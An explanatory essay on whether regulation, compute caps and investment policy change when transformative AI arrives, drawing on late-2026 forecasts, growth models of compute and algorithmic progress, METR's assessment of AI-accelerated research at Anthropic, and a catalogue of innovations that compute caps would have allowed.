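# Does policy change how fast transformative AI arrives? Regulation, investment and explainability requirements

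## What would it mean for policy to change when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, subsidise data centres, set conditions on what AI companies may sell, and sometimes require companies to explain how their software reached a decision about a person. Do such policies change when transformative AI arrives, and if so, by how much? The answer matters to people who want more time because they think nobody yet knows how to control highly capable AI, and to people who want to avoid delay because they expect large medical and economic gains or fear that a rival country will get there first.

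An AI timeline is a forecast of when a specified AI capability will exist. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution over years and quote the median, the year by which they think the capability has a 50% chance of existing.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects in the world, but a timeline dates a capability, which can exist for some time before it changes an economy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several dates that people conflate when they talk about timelines, including when a system with particular capabilities exists, when it has some impact in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. A policy could move one of these dates by years without affecting another.

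### Development, release and widespread use

Three dates matter most for policy. Development is the date when a developer has a working model with a given capability. Release is the date when the developer offers the finished model to the public, or to one market. Widespread use is the date when enough firms and households have rebuilt their work around the technology for its effects to show.

AI companies can already use a model internally well before they release it, even when no law delays the release. According to dates that the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses in its modelling, Anthropic put its Claude Mythos Preview model to work internally on February 24, 2026 and announced it on April 7. The capability had therefore existed inside the company for at least six weeks before the announcement, and even then Anthropic gave access only to selected partners,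 not to the general public.

A law that lets only licensed doctors sign prescriptions is an example of a rule that moves only one date. Even if an AI system diagnosed better than any doctor and a company sold it in every pharmacy, patients would still need a doctor's signature. The law would delay widespread use in medicine without changing when the capability exists, and it need not delay release.

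Delays at an early stage carry over to later stages more easily than the reverse. A legal cap that delays a model's training also delays its release and use, while a delay in the market slows work in the laboratory only indirectly.

### What goes into progress

Policy affects AI progress through its inputs, six of which matter here. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or chips. Export controls, chip taxes, legal caps and data-centre subsidies all change how much of it a developer can get. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Governments have less influence over it, but they can restrict what researchers publish, impose security requirements that slow the spread of methods, or halt work on models that fail a safety test. Immigration rules and public research grants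 affect the supply of researchers.

Rules on how a company may use its own models in-house affect AI research labour, which is the work AI systems do to build their successors. Copyright and privacy law govern data. Subsidies, tax treatment, liability rules and anything that makes AI products harder to sell affect funding.

Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic progress to get what they call effective compute. A policy that slows one leaves the other compounding, though the two are linked because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce better methods. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model also accounts for the fact that a software improvement helps only once a developer has trained a model with it. The group says this change also lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

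Until recently, these models treated AI research labour as a minor factor. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of four of its researchers' eleven-week stay at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and its interval for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors.) Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check most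 of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

Even a speed-up at the low end of that range matters for policy, because it comes from models used inside the company, some of them unreleased. A law about what the company may offer to the public does not restrict that use.

### Counterfactual delay, and why it is hard to measure

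The counterfactual delay of a policy is how much later an event happens with the policy than it would have without it. If T₁ is the date with the policy and T₀ the date without it, the delay is T₁ − T₀, which is negative when the policy brings the event forward. We can observe only one of these dates. Drug researchers solve the equivalent problem with a control group, but AI capability has a single frontier, advanced by a handful of companies, so there is no comparable group without the policy.

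Comparisons between countries help a little. Companies sometimes sell a model in one country months before they sell it in another, and researchers have measured these gaps. We can learn something about release from them, but very little about development, because the date the model was developed is the same for both countries.

Comparing forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive with and without government restrictions also doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because governments respond to AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting: the forecasts show which events tend to occur together, while policymakers want to know what causes what. For example, forecasters might give an earlier date for transformative AI if a government pauses AI development, even if they don't think the pause would speed it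 up, because governments are more likely to pause when transformative AI already looks alarmingly close.

The same pattern appears in the public argument. METR's findings had just persuaded Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) that progress was faster than they had thought, which led them to call it "incredibly urgent" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to pause or substantially slow frontier development. An analyst who later plotted restrictions against capabilities would find the two rising together.

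AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but they do not yet overcome the problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

Regulation can delay a product without delaying the technology. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and a regulator's review keeps it off one market until September. The company's engineers start on the next model in April, with the March model as an assistant, and finish it when they would have anyway. The review delays the release in that market by six months but does not delay development. It would also delay development if it took up the engineers' time or if the lost sales were large enough to cut the budget for chips, and both need to be checked case by case.

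Forecasting errors can also hide a policy's effect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best track records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated AI most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. With errors like these, if AI arrived six months later than forecast, it would be very hard to tell whether a policy had delayed it or the forecast was wrong.

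### Where timelines stand in late 2026

Forecasts moved a great deal during 2026, most of all at the AI Futures Project. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), executive director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's August update changed little.

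Since the METR report came out, Lifland and colleagues have all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the researcher milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

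They extend the recent growth in AI "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line, which gives the milestone in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Even on its most aggressive settings, the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%, so the evidence that brought the forecast forward also counts against the model. They say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that these would overturn the main result.

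Others are less sure. Mowshowitz gives the researcher milestone a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but if there is no effort to slow down, he would be surprised if nobody had come close by the end of 2028. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations themselves, citing OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on the companies' own work, which is messier than any test. He writes that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied. Naam uses little Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released data of that quality, while METR's finding is about Anthropic and about test scores. Both can be right if progress on tests is running well ahead of progress on real work. In that case the 2027 dates are too early, because building a successor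 takes real research.

Academic researchers gave much later dates in the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the survey a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098, and AI Impacts says it is not clear why the gap is so large. The survey took place in December 2024, before anything described above. About 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 for the analysis, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

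These forecasters differ as much in their assumptions about policy as in their dates. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that things go "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow AI down. It admitted that it had been unclear before, because its supplementary materials implied that it adjusted for such slowdowns while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its older dates are therefore hard to compare with its newer ones.

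The results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey are conditional on science continuing undisrupted, but it is unclear whether a legal pause would count as a disruption. Questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, normally resolve on what happens in the world, so forecasters have to allow for any laws and pauses they expect, whether or not they mention them. The same is true of any survey that simply asks when something will happen. In one such survey, respondents did mention policy. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience might exist, which is a different milestone from transformative AI, and the experts' reasons for their dates included regulation.

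| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Treatment of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (condition stated for the 2023 round) |
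| Caviola and Saad, early 2025 | Computers capable of subjective experience | 50% by 2050 | Respondents weighed regulation themselves |

A forecast that rules out slowdowns estimates T₀, the date without restrictive policy. A forecast that allows for them is closer to T₁. Subtracting one from the other would give the delay that experts expect from policy only if the same people had given both dates, for the same milestone, at the same time. The fifteen-year gap between 2027 and 2042 mostly reflects different milestones, different people and two years of news between the forecasts.

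### What experts expect governments to do

If the AI Futures dates assume that nobody intervenes, it matters how likely intervention is. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European specialists a version of that question. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in rounds meant to bring out disagreements rather than settle them. Of the 203 people invited, 29 responded, 22 of them in the first round, which ran from April 16 to May 7, 2024.

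One statement in that round was that safety concerns would lead, within the next few years, to severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger and more capable models, including open-source ones. Of the roughly 22 panelists who answered, nine (41%) thought this unlikely, nine (41%) were neutral and two thought it likely. More of them wanted such restrictions than expected them, with 48% rating them desirable or very desirable and 24% undesirable.

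The other answers were consistent with this. Among respondents, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Only 19% thought it likely that the EU's approach would hinder innovation and send companies and talent elsewhere, while 46% thought it unlikely. In the second round, 58% agreed that the EU should regulate chips and computing infrastructure directly.

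The sample was tiny and entirely European. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, had not yet entered into force. The statement also combines development and deployment, so a respondent who expected tight limits on selling models but none on building them had no good way to say so. Still, Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the absence of concrete restrictions on large models had proved the panel right.

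By November 2026 the most active area of policy was inspection. Mother Jones describes requirements for independent audits slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and argument in Congress, while access for outside evaluators such as METR still depended on company policy. An audit can lead to a restriction, but it doesn't slow development unless someone has the power to act on the result.

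### Does regulation delay the benefits and leave the dangers on schedule?

Some people who think about AI timelines expect regulation to greatly slow the widespread use of AI but barely slow the development of dangerous capabilities. One of their reasons is that automation threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals who are organised, politically visible and used to defending their work through licensing. Agencies can often protect these professionals by stretching powers they already have. Limits on building powerful models have no comparable group behind them. In the United States, such limits would probably need a new federal law, which Congress, the president or the courts could block. They would also face opposition from a rich industry and the argument that China would take the lead. If this is right, a system able to cause a catastrophe could exist while humans still did most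 of the work in the economy.

The usual reply is that a tax or limit on chips would delay both development and widespread use, because developers need chips to train models and customers need them to run models. People on the other side mostly agree, but they argue that such a measure is much harder to pass than a rule protecting a profession, so the remaining dispute is about politics. The Delphi panel's answers somewhat support their view of the politics, though 22 answers are limited evidence.

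People also disagree about how much policy could change the date. If effective compute doubles more than once a year, a tax that doubles the price of chips halves what a fixed budget buys, which sets a developer back by one doubling, or less than a year. Growth then continues at the same rate as before. A longer delay requires slowing that growth, for example with a tax that keeps rising or with controls on chip production itself, and dealing with countries that do not join in.

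Rules on how AI is used may also affect its development by reducing revenue. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on a standard index of AI capability. Revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips, and a country that kept AI out of law, medicine and finance would reduce it. The effect could be small, since investors have been willing to pay for computing power well ahead of sales, and it would be smaller still if only one country adopted such rules.

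## How much later would capabilities come if computing power grew more slowly?

Slower growth in compute sets a developer back further each year, whereas a one-off cut sets it back by a fixed number of months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how large the growing delay would be. The paper considers companies' spending plans rather than laws, but the arithmetic is the same whatever slows the supply of chips.

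METR's time horizon measures capability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, which raises the question of how much of the increase in time horizon it caused.

### From compute to time horizons

The model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon. C is training compute, which goes into the run that produces the finished model, and E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The starting assumption is that effective compute determines the time horizon:

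Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The other assumption concerns how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Both are positive. Since the 1990s, economists have used equations of this form to describe research.

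Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into the growth rate of A, and the right side becomes E^λ divided by A^β. That ratio settles at a steady value only if its top and bottom grow equally fast. Writing g( ) for a growth rate, this gives

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but at a rate that dwindled towards zero.

The growth rate of the time horizon then depends on both kinds of compute:

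g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

The symbol γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's total R&D compute, R = C + E. Substituting the earlier result gives their main equation:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Since the horizon and R&D compute had both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. The horizon's growth rate is therefore a fixed multiple of compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

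Compute enters this equation twice, through larger training runs and through more experiments. The paper measures γ at about 0.454 and uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI of about 0.95 for λ/β, so the two matter almost equally.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each family comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

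Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark start at its own level. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattened for the biggest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the largest short of data. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949.

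This is moderate support for the model. The evidence comes from two families, and for most points the researchers inferred the horizon from other benchmarks instead of measuring it directly. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive, and they note that other theories could also predict a constant γ. They also tried a version in which γ falls as compute rises, which fitted slightly better (0.972) and made the projected delays much longer.

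### The projections, and what has happened since

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute keeps to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast assumes that growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that the amount of computation each dollar buys keeps rising at its historical pace.

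On those assumptions, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens while compute is growing slowly. If γ falls with compute, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

These dates are no longer current. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Those three doublings would have taken 21 months on the old trend. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model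 capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was getting harder still.

The spending plan is also more than a year old, and it covered one company. The slowdown in it was not due until about 2028, so we can't yet tell whether it will happen. There is little sign of one so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

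### A worked example

Going from a model with a 16-hour horizon to one with a 167-hour horizon, about one month of full-time work, takes about 3.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 13.5 months. Under the proportional rule, if compute grew half as fast, each doubling would take eight months and the same increase would take about 27 months, a delay of about 13.5 months.

| Cut in the growth rate of compute | Time per doubling | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Delay |
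|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 13.5 months | none |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 15 months | 1.5 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 54 months | 40.5 months |

The delay grows more than proportionally as the growth of compute is cut. It is also longer for more distant targets. A horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) is about seven doublings away, and halving the growth of compute would delay it by about 28 months.

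This example illustrates the rule but probably overstates the delay. Algorithmic progress would slow some time after compute growth did. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months, somewhat longer in a slowdown, and researchers would still benefit from the old pace in the meantime. The 16-hour figure is also a lower bound from the spring of 2026, so months had already passed by the time METR published its November findings.

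### Is compute the bottleneck, or research labour?

The model's weakest assumption is that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose it because it is plausible and keeps the equations simple, but they acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips.

An extended version of the model counts human researchers as well as compute. Staff has about two-thirds of the weight in research input, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked example, the same increase in the horizon takes about 24.5 months instead of 27.

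That reassuring result depends on research labour growing slowly. If AI systems doing research made total research labour grow as fast as compute, and that growth continued after compute growth slowed, then with the same weights, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the horizon by only about a third. But these AI systems also run on chips, and if slower compute growth slows their research too, the original result still holds.

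The recent trend is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the model. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, so its growth rate rose by 75%. The model implies that the growth rate of R&D compute should also have risen by about 75%, but METR was confident that training compute at Anthropic had not started growing faster. Either research labour matters more than the model allows, or compute for experiments grew faster while compute for training did not. The dispute over METR's findings is largely about which of these happened.

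### How much does AI speed up AI research?

METR has timed developers on tasks with and without AI to measure how much AI speeds up their work, but in February METR (2026) called the data from its latest experiment an unreliable signal. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured speed-up downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who used several AI agents at once.

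Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people judging their own output. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but that they would never have spent days on.

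Counting code is another option. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) set out a formula for turning that eightfold rise into a speed-up for a researcher:

U = [b × h^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times as productive a researcher becomes, b is the share of their time spent coding before AI, h is how many times faster AI makes coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If σ is 1, U equals h^b and code output rises by a factor of h. An eightfold rise in code output then makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding, and 1.9 times as productive if they spent 30%.

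Software progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because researchers also need chips to test what they write. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress 1.8 times as fast, and researchers who are 1.9 times as productive make it 1.4 times as fast. On these illustrative numbers, writing eight times as much code less than doubles the speed of progress.

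METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Staff told the investigators that AI mostly works as an assistant and rarely contributes on its own.

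*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold. However, automating more of the research could make the true acceleration larger than the index shows.

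Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its work substantially, though by less than twofold. In the confidential version of its report, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's higher figure includes unreleased models.

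These differences look small, but they matter because companies tie their safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

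The evidence from OpenAI is less dramatic. In Naam's charts, the length of real tasks that AI could handle there grew only slowly from June to October.

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the reason. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour with fixed compute, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

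This revives the idea that compute sets the pace. It does not contradict METR's finding on training compute, because most R&D compute is not used for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. However, Tadepalli's account is a quick model in a blog post, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking it.

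### When AI does the research

Better algorithms make more capable models, which speed up research, and faster research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop becomes strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up with no growth in staff or compute.

Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They measure how much extra research effort raises the level of algorithms in the long run, how much better algorithms raise capability, and how much extra capability raises research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress feeds on itself. If it is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the added research effort can offset, and growth fades unless someone keeps adding inputs.

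From limited public data, they calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and has been rising lately. They call this a rough calculation. They found no public figures on how much compute companies use to run AI as a researcher, and an earlier attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

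Below that threshold, something like the proportional rule still holds. If the loop has strength s, where 1 is the threshold, it multiplies the long-run growth from staff and compute by 1/(1 − s). At 9 parts in 15, s is 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.5, so halving the growth of both staff and compute halves the growth of capability. A slowdown in compute can therefore still slow progress even if AI does a great deal of the research.

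Above the threshold the rule breaks down, and a model from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an idea of how badly. Gan's frontier runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering (F = 0) to one that surpasses human scientists in every field (F = 1), and it advances at

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is installed compute, x is the share that goes to research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F. This productivity rises tenfold between the starting capability and the target. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If compute doubles every six months, reaching the target takes 18 months, and the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 of them.

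If compute grows half as fast, the same equation gives about 22.5 months, a quarter longer than at the original growth rate. Under the rule in Whitfill and colleagues' paper, the time would double. Even if compute stopped growing, Gan's frontier would finish in about 32 months. Gan assumed these parameters to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them, so the numbers show only how much the answer depends on the loop.

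The loop may stall. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI probably improves some parts of model-building more than others, especially those where results are easy to check. If training needs two processes and AI makes only one more efficient, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and progress stalls after a spurt. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity can only double in efficiency.

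At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. The company expects the bottlenecks to keep moving, and it argues that most progress in AI comes from running many incremental experiments, which Claude does well. In one test, the company's researchers asked Claude what it would have done next at moments when a colleague had taken a research session in a wrong direction. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the colleague's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Where the human had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so they are still poor substitutes for a researcher with good judgement.

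The kind of capability also matters for transformative AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could improve in a runaway loop without broad ones doing the same. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, so even a lasting doubling there could bring forward superhuman AI researchers by more than it brings forward an economic transformation.

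### What this means for policy

How much a rule delays a capability depends on how far it lowers a growth rate and for how long. A legal cap on compute could cut the stock of chips once or slow its growth permanently, depending on whether legislators let the cap rise over time.

Which growth rate a rule should target depends on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, which is disputed. Suppose a law kept AI models out of AI research altogether, a much stricter measure than the waiting periods some people propose. If the company moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra, its pace would fall to 1.2 times the old one. That is a 40% cut, which means a delay of about nine months in the worked example. If AI accounts for only half of the extra, the cut is 25% and the delay is 4.5 months. The delay would be shorter still on Tadepalli's account, and he concludes that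 the evidence favours rules that restrict R&D compute. These figures come from applying one company's benchmark scores to the whole industry's time horizon, so the difference between the two delays is more informative than either delay alone.

Rules on selling AI weaken a different feedback loop, in which revenue pays for chips and data that raise capability. Subsidies for capital spending strengthen this loop. If regulation kept AI from earning any revenue, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration would depend only on the loop inside the laboratory, which would continue as long as investors funded it.

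The timing of a cut in compute growth also matters. It lowers the growth of capability roughly in proportion while the loop is below the threshold, but by much less once the loop is above it. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that the loop has been getting stronger, so a rule that takes three years to pass could target compute after it has stopped being the main limit on progress.

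## Would a legal cap on computing power slow AI research?

Whether a cap on compute slows research depends on which compute it limits. Lawmakers could limit the size of a training run, the number of chips a developer holds, or the amount of compute used for research. They could also require developers to report large training runs. These rules affect different steps of development, and a developer can lawfully adapt to each.

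### Four kinds of limit

A reporting threshold is a number of computing operations above which a developer must notify a regulator or submit a model for testing. It does not block any step of development by itself, since a developer can simply file the report. If the law does not count the compute used in post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), a developer could also train just below the threshold and then improve the model in post-training. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter for deciding which models a law covers, and recommends pairing them with tests of what the models can do.

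A cap on the size of training runs blocks the large final run that produces a finished model, but researchers can still run small experiments, using the chips the large run would have taken. Their main lawful response is to find better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer limited to runs 100 times smaller than today's largest would match today's models in a little over four years.

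A cap on hardware limits how many chips a developer may own or use. It makes large runs very slow and blocks research on how to make thousands of chips work together. Developers could respond by running the permitted chips for longer. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so eight of them running continuously would take almost five months to perform 10²³ operations. That is a long time for a commercial laboratory, but one willing to wait could do it.

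A cap on research compute limits experiments and possibly the AI systems that help design them. Of the four limits, it most directly affects the discovery of new methods. Developers could respond by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner. If the law sets the cap as a share of a company's compute, a company that buys more chips may also use more compute for research.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

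Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, asked how much past research a cap would have allowed. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Both companies had published unusually detailed accounts of their training. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the hardware.

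The 36 innovations took very different amounts of computation to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying these language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A method for training models to predict several words at once took almost 10,000 times as many. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Most of those nine still needed a lot of hardware.

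Barnett then counted how many innovations fell under various caps. A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations), would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The two caps would not have blocked the same set of innovations, as four examples from the catalogue show.

| Innovation | Operations | Hardware (trillion operations per second) | Cap at GPT-2's compute | Cap at 8 H100s |
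|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | Allowed | Allowed |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many chips) | Negligible | 50,000 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Removing duplicate lines from training text | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2,000 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Tensor parallelism (splits each layer over many chips) | 7 × 10²² | 64,000 | Blocked | Blocked |

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He concludes the same about the effect of US chip export controls on algorithmic research in rival countries.

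A fixed cap would block more innovations over time, however. Excluding innovations with negligible costs, the number of operations used rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The hardware used rose 2.14-fold a year, while performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending more, not just benefiting from cheaper chips. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then, even though they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

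There are several reasons to doubt the figure of one half. The catalogue counts only published experiments, and a laboratory may try many ideas for each one that works. It leaves out closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scale. For each method, it counts the research that introduced it, which often used only small models. The catalogue therefore understates the compute researchers used. But they had plenty of compute and could probably have found the same methods with less.

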